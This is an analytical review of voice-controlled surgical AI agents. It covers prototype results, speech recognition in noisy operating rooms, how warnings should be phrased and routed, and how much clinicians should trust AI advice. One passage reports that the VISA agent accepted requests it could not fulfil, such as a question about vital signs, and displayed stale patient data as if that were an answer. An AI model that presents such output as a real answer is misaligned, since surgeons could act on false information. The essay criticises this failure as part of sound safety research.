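Park, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control*, describe VISA, a voice agent for surgeons who operate with the da Vinci robot. VISA does not move the robot. It puts patient data, CT scans or a three-dimensional model of the lungs over the surgical video, in five steps:

1. **Wake word.** A small speech model listens for "davinci", then records the command until it detects four seconds of silence.
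2. **Transcription.** A larger speech model turns the recording into text.
3. **Correction.** A language model repairs likely mishearings, such as "city" for "CT". It uses the last three commands to work out what a phrase like "zoom in" refers to, and rejects requests that VISA cannot handle.
4. **Choice of tool.** The language model passes the command to one of three smaller agents, which handle patient data, CT scans and anatomical models.
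5. **Action.** That agent works out what to do and with which settings. If the surgeon says "move front, front, front", for example, it moves the scan forward by three times the usual distance.

Other systems also reply aloud. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* adds a filter, because people in an operating room mostly talk to each other. A language model labels each utterance as a medical command or chatter, using the last five exchanges as context.

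VISA takes about two seconds to recognise its wake word, then waits through four seconds of silence before the language model begins a series of calls. A surgeon who wants to see a scan can probably tolerate this delay. But if the team has agreed that the word "bleeding" silences the agent, the word has to work immediately, so a separate detector should listen for it and bypass these steps.

For voice agents that talk to patients, *When Patients Cut In* (2026) sets the practical limit for the language model alone at about one second before the first word of output. Speech recognition and synthesis add further delay. The SURGENT system of Shi and colleagues takes about 30 seconds to plan an operation, but it does this slow reasoning in advance so that it can respond within three seconds during surgery. Three seconds is still too long when a surgeon is closing a clip. A warning that the agent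 starts itself needs no wake word or transcription, and designers could record the few most urgent phrases beforehand so that no model has to compose them.

### What four prototypes have achieved

Two other prototypes let the surgeon control image analysis by voice. *Beyond Rigid AI* (Seenivasan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Perception Agent, which outlines an instrument or a piece of gauze on request. *Speak, Segment, Track, Navigate* (Mao, Creighton and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for operations at the base of the skull. It follows the drill and overlays hidden nerves on the image. None of the tests took place during a live operation.

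| System | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| VISA | 240 commands, with video and scans from one lung patient | 89.2% carried out correctly at the first attempt |
| Perception Agent | public recordings of robotic surgery, and videos of artificial tissue | overlap of 0.963 with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect |
| Skull-base system | a laboratory set-up, three trials by one user | drill tip located to within 2.3 mm on average |
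| Smart operating room | a laboratory prototype | estimated 0.15 to 0.2 seconds to the first output |

VISA handled 89.2% of commands correctly without the user repeating them, including some that it misheard and then corrected. It got every step right for only 65.8%. When users could repeat a command, the success rate rose to 95.8%. Park and colleagues tested the wake word separately, and VISA detected it in 266 of 300 attempts. If wake-word and command failures are independent, about one request in five would fail the first time.

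Failures that look like answers are more worrying. Park and colleagues gave VISA 15 requests it could not fulfill, and it wrongly accepted three. One was a question about whether the patient's vital signs were stable, though VISA had no access to vital signs. When it accepted such requests, it either displayed the previous patient information or hid the display. A surgeon might mistake the old information for an answer. The same 15 phrases, spoken over an hour without the wake word, never activated VISA, but a surgical team says far more than 15 phrases in an hour.

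The Perception Agent learns to recognise a new instrument when the surgeon moves it, by tracking points across the image and picking out those that move together. Its outlines were almost as good as those it produced when a person first marked the instrument by hand, which scored 0.965. But the comparison covered only three instruments, and both methods scored lower on a second measure of overlap, at 0.715 and 0.738. For gauze and artificial tissue, the researchers judged the results only by eye. Seenivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the agent struggles with unfamiliar objects that stay still. This makes it better suited to instruments than to ducts, which may not move until someone pulls on them.

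In the skull-base system, the surgeon touches four landmarks with the tip of the drill and names them aloud, so that the software can line up the preoperative model with the image. The whole set-up took under two minutes. The average error was 2.3 mm, and Mao and colleagues point out that important nerves and vessels in this area lie only millimetres from the tissue the surgeon removes. So the overlay could help a surgeon get oriented, but it could not show how close the drill can safely go. Depth was the hardest thing to measure. When the software relied on depth estimated from the video alone, the average error was 16 to 22 mm, nearly all of it along the line of sight. Mao and colleagues plan to test the system with surgeons next.

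The smart operating room has the fastest response time in the table, but its developer calculated that time from the design rather than measuring it. The paper also gives no error rate for the filter that separates commands from chatter. This is an important omission because filtering errors would cause the system to ignore the surgeon or act on jokes.

### Recognising words and speakers in a noisy room

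An agent that follows the team's conversation has a harder task than one that waits for a wake word, because it has to understand people who are not speaking to it. It also has to know who is talking, since "stop" means something different when the surgeon says it than when a student says it in casual conversation.

*ReflectOR* (Fumi, Bombieri and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several models transcribed a simulated repair of a swollen aorta, performed in Italian by a surgeon with two students. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing or added words as a share of the words spoken, was 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41.2% for Whisper, a widely used speech model. Gemini 2.5 Pro also identified speakers best, with errors in 10.9% of the speaking time, compared with 26.4% for the worst system.

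At the lowest of these error rates, about two thirds of ten-word sentences would contain at least one mistake if mistakes were spread evenly. Many mistakes would be harmless, but a missing "not" or a wrong number could reverse the meaning. The test covered only five minutes of speech from three people, far fewer than take part in a heart operation. But the models date from mid-2025, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

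Fumi and colleagues designed their system to help teams review an operation afterwards, when someone can check the transcript. De Luca and Varni found automatic transcription and speaker separation unreliable on recordings from a single room microphone, where people also switched between English and German, and two annotators had to correct the output by hand. *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics* (2026) also reports manual correction of speaker labels because of noise. A live agent has nobody to make these corrections. Giving each person a microphone would help with both transcription and speaker separation, because the agent would get a clearer signal and know whose microphone it came from.

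The agent also makes fewer mistakes when it knows what people are likely to say. *A knowledge-driven framework for surgical safety check integration* (Shi, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines speech recognition, speaker identification and rules based on the World Health Organization's checklist. If the plan is for the left eye, the item passes when the surgeon confirms the left eye, and the system raises an alert when the surgeon names the right. If a nurse gives the correct eye when the surgeon should have answered, the system asks for confirmation.

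In simulated operating rooms with medium to high noise, the full system cut the word error rate from 18.7% to about 13.5%. It checked 93.8% of checklist items correctly, against 91.5% for speech recognition alone. But in a further test, its decisions matched those of human judges only 73.7% of the time, so recognizing words well did not guarantee good decisions. These results favor a small set of agreed phrases, such as "view confirmed" and "controlled". The agent could still use open conversation as background, but it should not act differently because of a sentence it may have misheard.

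### Who should hear the message

Zachmann and colleagues argue for targeted messages. Alarms that everyone can hear are less likely to be missed, but they also disturb people who have nothing to do with the problem. Suppose an agent gives ten messages during an operation with eight people in the room, and each message concerns two of them. If it speaks every message aloud, it causes 80 interruptions, 60 of them to people who cannot use the message.

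Private messages can split the team's shared mental model. Suppose the agent tells only the anaesthetist that the patient has lost a litre of blood. The anaesthetist starts a transfusion while the surgeon, unaware of the total, begins another hour of dissection. Each acts sensibly on what they know, but they no longer have a common plan. Zachmann and colleagues recognise this danger and want critical information to reach everyone who needs it. Three cases illustrate the difficulty of deciding who that is.

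The agent should warn the whole team about heavy bleeding. The surgeon has to find the source, the anaesthetist has to support the blood pressure, the scrub nurse has to prepare clamps and swabs, and the circulating nurse may have to fetch blood. If the agent chose recipients by job title, it might leave out the circulating nurse, who does not treat the patient directly but could cause the longest delay. If the surgeon has already called out the bleeding, the agent does not need to repeat it.

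If the agent suspects that a syringe contains ten times the intended dose, it should first tell the anaesthesia clinicians. The surgeon cannot check the syringe, and an alarm might interrupt a difficult stitch. The message should go to the person holding the syringe as well as the supervisor, because in the protamine case the senior anaesthetist was already overloaded and could easily have missed a private message. If nobody responds and the drug is about to be given, the agent should speak aloud. If the patient has already received the wrong dose, the surgeon also needs to know, because the patient may become unstable.

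If the agent suspects that the surgeon is about to cut the main bile duct, it should say so aloud, even with trainees watching. A public warning may embarrass the surgeon, who may then defend the decision or switch the agent off, but the patient's safety matters more than the embarrassment. If the agent warned only the surgeon, and the surgeon wrongly dismissed the warning, nobody else could help. The surgical assistant would not know to look again, and the scrub nurse would hand over the clip applier as usual. Comments on slow or clumsy technique can wait until after the operation, and only the surgeon needs to hear them.

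The surgeon can make the public warning easier to accept by telling the trainees at the time-out that the agent will interrupt for grave dangers and will often be wrong. The agent can help by describing the anatomy without mentioning the surgeon. It can say "third structure entering the gallbladder", which everyone can check, rather than "you have misidentified the duct", which may start an argument.

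In these cases, the agent should send each message to the people who can act on it. It should speak aloud if others would change what they are doing once they knew, or if one person missing the message could lead to irreversible harm. Every message, including the private ones, should also appear on a side screen that anyone can read. If a private message changes the plan, the person who received it should tell the team. In the blood-loss example, the agent should speak aloud because the surgeon might shorten the operation.

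Some patients are awake during surgery, under local or regional anaesthesia, and would hear a warning too. For those operations, the team might prefer earpieces for all staff, or agreed phrases that are clear to staff without frightening the patient.

### From a question to a call to stop

Graded assertiveness is a way of challenging a colleague in steps, starting gently and becoming firmer if the danger remains. One version taught to clinical teams, PACE, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A surgical assistant who is unsure of the anatomy might begin with a question and end by telling the surgeon to stop.

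| Step | What an assistant might say | What an agent might say |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Are you happy that's the cystic duct?" | "Third structure, upper left." |
| Concern | "I'm worried that's the main duct." | "Possible main duct." |
| Proposal | "Let's look again before we clip." | "Check before clipping." |
| Call to stop | "Stop. Don't clip." | "Stop. Possible main duct." |

The survey by Hughes and colleagues suggests why people need a gentle way to begin. A nurse found it intimidating to interrupt a senior surgeon just to say they had not heard. A surgical resident reported that residents hesitate to stop the operation when the senior surgeon's instructions are unclear. Suggesting that the surgeon is wrong must be harder than asking the surgeon to repeat a sentence. But the survey cannot show that teams who learn these steps cause fewer injuries.

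Escalating in steps protects a junior team member who may be mistaken, and it gives the senior person a chance to explain or reconsider before the challenge becomes an order. An agent doesn't need that protection, but the surgeon still benefits from the chance to explain. Designers should therefore keep the range from mild to firm challenges without making the agent start with the mildest every time. The agent need only mention a third structure while the surgeon is still clearing fat from the area, but it should go straight to "stop" if the jaws of the clip applier are closing.

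A question is also a poor way for the agent to begin. In the simulator experiments on disruption, surgeons were slowed down by tasks that required a response, as a question does. The surgeon might also think the agent needs the information for its own records. If the agent instead briefly states what it has detected, the surgeon can look without having to answer.

Each phrase should also mean the same thing in every operation. People convey urgency through tone, and colleagues who know each other can tell real alarm from mild doubt. An agent has no such history with the team, and a synthetic voice that sounded more and more anxious would probably irritate people. Wadhera and colleagues found fewer communication breakdowns after heart surgery teams adopted standard wording, which is some evidence for fixed phrases, though not for phrases in a machine's voice.

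### Repeating the message back

In closed-loop communication, the receiver repeats the message and the sender confirms it. If the surgeon asks for 5,000 units of heparin, the anaesthetist answers "5,000 units of heparin", and the surgeon says "correct". The repetition reveals a misheard number before anyone gives the drug.

Mishearing can go unnoticed when people don't routinely repeat messages back. In the survey by Hughes and colleagues, 58% of respondents said they asked people to repeat themselves, but 36% tried to anticipate the next instruction. One medical student described staying quiet and hoping to have guessed right. A nurse felt uncomfortable asking again after the second time. If everyone repeats each message, whether or not they heard it well, nobody has to admit that they did not hear.

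Reading instructions back is easy for the agent and helps catch the kind of transcription errors found in the tests. In an invented example, if the agent misheard one instruction in ten and the surgeon noticed nine out of ten of those mistakes when they were read back, only one instruction in a hundred would go wrong unnoticed. However, a surgeon who has heard many correct repetitions may stop listening to them.

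The agent should therefore repeat only instructions whose effect nobody can see straight away. If the surgeon asks for a CT scan and it appears, that is confirmation enough. If the surgeon asks for a reminder in fifteen minutes, the agent should say "reminder in fifteen minutes", because if it had misheard "fifteen" as "fifty", nobody would otherwise find out until too late. When the agent cannot do what the surgeon asked, it should say so. VISA would have done much better to say "no access to vital signs" than to show an old display.

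Closing the loop is harder when the agent warns a person, because having the surgeon repeat every warning would make each interruption longer. For most warnings, the agent could treat a visible response, such as the surgeon withdrawing the clip applier or moving the camera to look again, as an acknowledgement. For a drug dose or a blood result, the anaesthetist should repeat the number, since a misheard number can do harm and no camera can show what the anaesthetist heard.

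A correct repetition proves only that the message arrived, not that the agent identified the duct correctly.

### Stating uncertainty in a few words

An agent that has two seconds to speak cannot explain its confidence interval, so the best compromise is probably to use one of two words whose meanings the department fixes in advance. "Possible" could mean that the agent is more likely to be wrong than right, and "probable" that it is more likely to be right. The department needs to fix the meanings because people differ widely in how they interpret such words. A spoken percentage, such as "34 percent main duct", would make the surgeon interpret a number while holding a clip applier, but the percentage can go on the side screen for anyone who wants it.

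The agent also has to keep uncertainty separate from urgency, since a grave warning can be worth giving even when it is probably false. In "Stop. Possible main duct," the agent uses "stop" to convey how much could go wrong in the next second and "possible" to convey that it may well be mistaken. If the agent spoke firmly only when it was confident, it would sound hesitant when giving its most important warnings.

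The reason for the agent's uncertainty is often more useful than its size, because a report of "low confidence" alone doesn't help the team decide what to do. If the agent says "duct unclear, smoke", the surgeon can clear the smoke. If it says "duct unclear, hidden by fat", the surgeon may need to dissect further. Similarly, when the checklist system of Shi, Fan and colleagues is unsure what someone said, it asks them to repeat it.

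The agent should be most careful when it reassures the team. The checklist system marks an item green and announces "Checklist complete" when the words, the speaker and the plan all match. This is reasonable for a patient's name, which the software can compare with the record. But software still misjudges the critical view too often for an agent to announce "safe to clip". It could instead say "two structures visible", which the surgeon can check on the screen, and let the surgeon decide whether to clip.

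## How much the agent's advice should count

A surgeon who hears "possible main duct" from the agent has to decide how much to trust it, and may trust it too much or too little. A hospital can observe how much surgeons trust such advice, but has to work out separately how much trust it deserves.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

When the advice is a number, researchers measure its influence by the weight of advice:

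weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an anaesthetist thinks the patient has lost 400 ml of blood, the agent estimates 800 ml, and the anaesthetist settles on 500 ml. The anaesthetist has moved 100 ml of the 400 ml towards the agent's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 100 / 400, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the anaesthetist ignored the agent, and a weight of 1 means they fully accepted its estimate. Averages can mislead, because a group may average 0.5 when everyone splits the difference or when half ignore the agent and half copy it.

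The weight that the advice deserves depends on how accurate each party is. If neither estimate tends to run high or low, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the agent a weight of

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

where *s* is the typical size of the anaesthetist's error and *a* that of the agent's. With errors of 200 ml and 100 ml, the agent deserves a weight of 0.8, and the best estimate is 720 ml. The anaesthetist who settled on 500 ml gave the agent too little weight.

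Their errors may be related, for example because both overlook blood that has soaked into the drapes. If *r* is the correlation between the errors, the formula becomes

*w* = (*s*² − *r* *s* *a*) / (*s*² + *a*² − 2 *r* *s* *a*)

If the agent's errors and the anaesthetist's have a correlation of 0.5, the weight the agent's estimate should get rises to 1. The anaesthetist's estimate then adds nothing, because it is less accurate and largely repeats the agent's mistakes.

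Many surgical decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to clip a duct. For these, researchers look at appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The two possible errors are following bad advice (over-reliance) and rejecting good advice (under-reliance). A study has to count both, because a surgeon who ignored the agent completely would never follow bad advice but would reject all the good advice.

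An online experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* allows both counts. Thirty-five clinicians, 20 of them in surgery, listened to short accounts of badly injured children and decided under time pressure whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they also saw recommendations from a simulated AI, a quarter of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Many clinicians answered before the recommendation appeared, and could then change their answer:

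| First answer | Recommendation | Kept the first answer | Switched to the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | right | 51 | 15 |
| Right | wrong | 29 | 2 |

Clinicians corrected 23% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, and changed 6% of their right answers to wrong ones when the advice was wrong. Under-reliance was therefore a bigger problem than over-reliance. In the 274 decisions where clinicians saw the recommendation before moving on, they were right 61% of the time, but would have been right 74% of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

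The odds of a correct decision were still 1.8 times as high with the recommendations as without any AI support, though 12 of the 35 clinicians said they had ignored them. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency, so the experiment may understate over-reliance.

### What a warning about the duct should change

Bayes' rule gives the weight a warning deserves in a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a surgeon is 90% sure of having found the cystic duct. The agent warns in 80% of cases where the surgeon has the wrong duct and in 5% of cases where it is the right one. All figures in this example are invented.

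In 1,000 such situations, the surgeon would be wrong in 100 and the agent would warn in 80 of them. The surgeon would be right in 900 and the agent would warn in 45 of those. So 80 of the 125 warnings would be true:

P(error | warning) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

The warning is 16 times as likely when there is an error as when there is none, so it raises the chance of an error from 10% to 64%. The 16 is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strong the warning is as evidence.

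The figure of 16 holds only if the agent performs as well as usual in the cases that mislead surgeons. But inflamed tissue that hides the duct from the surgeon may hide it from the agent too. Suppose that in such tissue the agent detects only 30% of errors and gives false alarms in 10% of harmless cases. A warning is then three times as likely when there is an error as when there isn't, and it raises the chance of an error to only 25%.

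| Chance of an error before the warning | After a warning 16 times as likely with an error | After a warning 3 times as likely with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 2% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 1.5% |

When the chance of an error is 25%, the surgeon is probably right but should usually still pause. Suppose that cutting the main duct does 1,000 units of harm, that a second look does 5, and that it would reveal half of all errors. At a 25% chance of an error, the second look prevents 125 units of harm on average. It is worth taking whenever the chance of an error is above 1%, as it is for every warning in the table. By the same standard, a surgeon who is only 90% sure should look again even without a warning.

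Abandoning the planned operation has far more serious consequences for the patient than a second look, so it requires stronger evidence. A surgeon who believes the agent is wrong can therefore still reasonably stop and check.

The calculation also needs a realistic initial estimate of how likely the surgeon is to be wrong. Surgeons who cut the main duct have usually been misled by a visual illusion, so they may feel certain. If surgeons who say they are 99.5% sure are wrong in 2% of cases, the calculation should start from a 2% chance of error, not 0.5%.

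The agent's silence is also evidence. In the original example, it lowers the chance of an error from 10% to about 2%. In the inflamed tissue, it lowers the chance only to 8%, because the agent misses most errors there. A surgeon who learned to trust the agent's silence in easy operations would trust it far too much in a difficult one.

It therefore matters how often people and AI make the same mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which they made systematically different errors, and adding a single AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved accuracy. A surgeon and an agent watching the same camera image have less opportunity to make different errors. If the agent also uses the preoperative scan, it has evidence the camera image lacks, so its warnings should count for more.

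### Why a surgeon with an agent may do worse than the agent alone

Combining two imperfect judges does not always produce a better one. Suppose a surgeon answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, an agent does so 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 2. They disagree on the other 26, where the agent is right 18 times and the surgeon 8 times.

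The benefit of combining the surgeon's and the agent's judgments depends on how well the surgeon can tell who is right when they disagree. If the surgeon always picked the right side, the pair would score 98%. Picking at random would give 85%, which is worse than the agent alone. To beat the agent, the surgeon has to pick the right side in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements (69%).

In experiments, people working with AI have usually done better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations on average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, put that loss at 0.35 standard deviations and the gain over people alone at 0.53.

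The average combines gains and losses, and the difference matters for surgery. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues' data showed a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. People who know a task well may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The results varied greatly between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

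Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and also found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely get the full benefit of their combined strengths. A review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a stronger one would give doctors better advice, but they would benefit only if they recognised when to take it.

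How much the agent's advice should count therefore depends on the surgical task. Specialised systems that assess the critical view still make many errors on single frames, and a surgeon who can move the camera and feel the tissue probably does better. The surgeon's judgement should count most in that task, and the agent's advice should serve as a prompt to look again. A well-tested model may be better than the surgeon at estimating the risk of kidney failure from hundreds of facts in the record, and a surgeon who routinely adjusted its estimate could make it less accurate.

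*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a strongly validated system without good reason may be acting as irresponsibly as one who follows it uncritically. Strong validation requires evidence that the system works at this hospital, on patients like this one, and few surgical systems have such evidence.

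### What wrong advice does to experienced clinicians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, despite evidence that it is wrong. The clearest tests of it have involved radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and gave them suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

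Another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers each check the same scans for aneurysms (weak bulges in brain arteries) with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table gives the share of those scans that readers still rated as unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
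|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Much | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience protected readers in both experiments, but only the aneurysm study suggests that the protection can be complete, and it had just three readers at each level of experience. The mammography study compared right advice with wrong advice but had no group that read the same images unaided, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from good advice helping and how much from bad advice doing harm. The system was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

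Missing advice can do similar damage. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls such failures errors of omission, and calls following a wrong recommendation an error of commission. Errors of omission may be the greater danger in gallbladder surgery, because the agent will be silent most of the time.

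General training in AI may not prevent over-reliance on it. In a trial reviewed by Sánchez, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it reduced the effect. In another experiment, doctors received the same wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. So some of what researchers call automation bias may be the difficulty of judging any advice when one is unsure of the answer.

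These findings apply only partly to surgery. Radiologists judge finished images, while a surgeon can pull on the tissue and see what moves, and so has a better chance of discovering that the agent is wrong. But the surgeon also has less time and attention to spare. In the trauma experiment, where most clinicians had already answered before the advice appeared, wrong advice changed few right answers. In the mammography study, radiologists saw the suggestion while they were still deciding, which may be one reason wrong advice had a much larger effect.

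AI can also improve accuracy overall while leading to some errors through automation bias. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a study in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 cases of possible knee ligament injury. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors. The AI therefore cut the error rate by about nine percentage points, while automation bias caused errors in about 1.6% of assessments. A hospital would still want to use this system, but its staff should know to look for this kind of error.

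### How well surgeons judge an AI's output

Surgeons can reject bad advice only if they recognise it. *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 written scenarios. Five senior heart surgeons rated answers from five language models on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer was safe for the patient. The surgeons then read answers written by other expert surgeons and could revise their ratings.

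The surgeons withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and granted it in 2.59%. On the five criteria that Leon and colleagues considered most important, including patient safety, they withdrew it in 10.16% and granted it in 3.68%. The researchers conclude that surgeons tend to accept plausible but flawed answers.

In one scenario, five models had to recommend the size of the ring that a surgeon sews around a leaking heart valve to tighten it. The experts chose 36 to 38 mm. Four of the models recommended 30 to 32 mm and supported this with step-by-step reasoning and references to the anatomy. A ring that small can block the flow of blood out of the heart.

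In another scenario, a patient was deteriorating after a Fontan procedure, an operation that sends blood from the body to the lungs without a pumping chamber. The experts recommended giving fluid, but GPT-4 recommended a drug that removes it. The rest of its analysis was largely correct, so a surgeon skimming the answer could easily have missed the dangerous recommendation.

The revisions are weaker evidence of misplaced trust than they appear, because some surgeons may have changed their ratings out of deference to the experts. Agreement between the five surgeons was also barely better than chance, at 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose only to 0.13 after they saw the expert answers. The surgeons never wrote down their own treatment plans, so the study cannot show whether the AI would have changed them. The models tested, which included o1 and GPT-4, are much less capable than those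 of late 2026. Better models should make fewer such errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to find.

Surgeons also differ in how well they judge a picture. In *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?*, de Jong, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 26 surgeons to rate AI overlays that coloured the anatomy in 12 video clips of robot-assisted removal of the oesophagus. The team also measured how closely each overlay matched a careful manual outline. Novices' ratings were higher on average than those of more experienced surgeons, and followed these measurements less closely. Surgeons complained of overlays that flickered, spread across the plane where the surgeon would cut, or marked structures that were not there.

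By contrast, in the survey by Badaloni and colleagues, confidence in relying on validated AI tools did not differ significantly with experience. Together, the two studies suggest that novices are about as willing as experts to rely on an overlay but less able to tell when it is wrong. However, de Jong and colleagues' study included only eight novices, and rating an overlay is easier than deciding where to cut with one on the screen.

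Novices may also have the most to gain. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch videos of bowel operations with or without AI overlays. Three of the five videos contained real injuries, two to the ureter (the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder) and one to the pancreas.

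| Injury | Surgeons | Recognised with overlay | Recognised without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | all | 40.0% | 22.7% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | all | 50.7% | 28.0% |
| Pancreas | all | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| Pancreas | with advanced certification | 70.4% | 84.6% |
| Pancreas | without it | 81.3% | 63.3% |

The overlays significantly improved recognition of both ureter injuries, without causing surgeons to report more injuries in the two harmless videos. The gain came mainly from surgeons without an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery. Certified surgeons recognised the pancreatic injury less often with the overlay, perhaps because it distracted them, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

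With the overlay, at most a fifth of surgeons recognised either ureter injury while it was happening, compared with about one in twenty without it. The others who noticed an injury did so too late to prevent it, but early repair can still spare the patient harm. The surgeons knew that some videos would contain injuries, and they had nothing to do but watch. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software, but did not take part in the statistical analysis.

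### Whether stating confidence helps

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports Dratsch's suggestion that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias, but the mammography experiment did not test this. Showing probabilities makes sense only if they are calibrated, so that about 80% of the ducts the agent labels with 80% confidence are labeled correctly. An agent may be well calibrated on average and still overconfident in inflamed tissue, where the surgeon most needs an accurate probability.

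A general warning that an AI system is unreliable appears to be too weak to stop clinicians from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers had given them such a warning. The warning does not identify which pieces of advice are wrong. Too much precision can also mislead, because a probability with two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify (Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*).

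The agent could instead withhold its least reliable advice. The knee study estimated that hiding the outputs most likely to mislead clinicians would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. In surgery, this could backfire if the team took the agent's silence as reassurance, so an agent that withholds its reading should display "anatomy unclear" rather than nothing.

For gallbladder surgery, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* recommends that overlays distinguish structures the camera can see from those the software has inferred. The software could outline a duct with a solid line where it is visible and a dashed line where it probably runs under fat. The surgeon would then know where to dissect before trusting the outline. This distinction is more useful than a single confidence score for the whole image, but it also needs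 testing.

### Why explanations may not help

An explanation should help a surgeon reject bad advice, but it can also make bad advice more convincing. The models that chose too small a heart-valve ring gave detailed reasons for their choice. Sánchez notes that many explanations of a model's output are approximations that other software computes afterwards. They may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. *Unveiling the Algorithm* warns that one common method, which identifies the facts that most influenced a prediction, can be unstable when the input changes slightly.

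Explanations probably help most when the surgeon can check them faster than working out the answer alone. Sánchez suggests this is one reason AI has helped doctors find polyps and breast cancers but not solve difficult written cases. A doctor can check a spot that software marks on the bowel wall by looking at it, but has to repeat most of a language model's reasoning to check a paragraph of it. This is still a hypothesis, but it favours an agent that points to a third structure over one that argues the surgeon has the wrong duct.

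*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* cautions that a plausible heat map does not prevent over-reliance. The surgeon should use a region the agent highlights to decide where to look, and then apply the three conditions of the critical view without relying on the agent's label.

### Committing to a judgement first

If the surgeon names the structures before seeing the agent's reading, the agent cannot influence that first judgement. The evidence suggests that this protects against bad advice but makes good advice less effective. In the trauma experiment, clinicians who had already answered rarely switched to a wrong recommendation, but they kept 51 of 66 wrong answers when the recommendation was right.

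It is less clear whether committing first protected them. Clinicians made 12 decisions only after a wrong recommendation had appeared, and six of those decisions were wrong. That is close to the error rate without AI, about 45%, and the clinicians who waited may have faced harder cases or been less sure. Liu and colleagues found that clinicians benefited more from AI when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than one after the other. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did somewhat better on diagnosis and next steps. Both findings count against a rule that clinicians should always commit first.

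The best order therefore depends on who is more likely to be right and which error is worse. For the critical view, surgeons are probably still better judges than the software, and false reassurance could lead to an irreversible cut, so it makes sense for the surgeon and assistant to name the two structures aloud before the agent displays its reading. This order should apply only to planned checks. If the agent detects the main duct between the jaws of a closing clip, it should warn the team without waiting for anyone's opinion.

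A surgical team that commits to a judgement before seeing the agent's advice can still become overconfident when the agent agrees. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw the AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the most common reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Some extra confidence is reasonable when two independent judges agree, but not if the same inflamed tissue has misled both.

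### Showing the agent's record on similar cases

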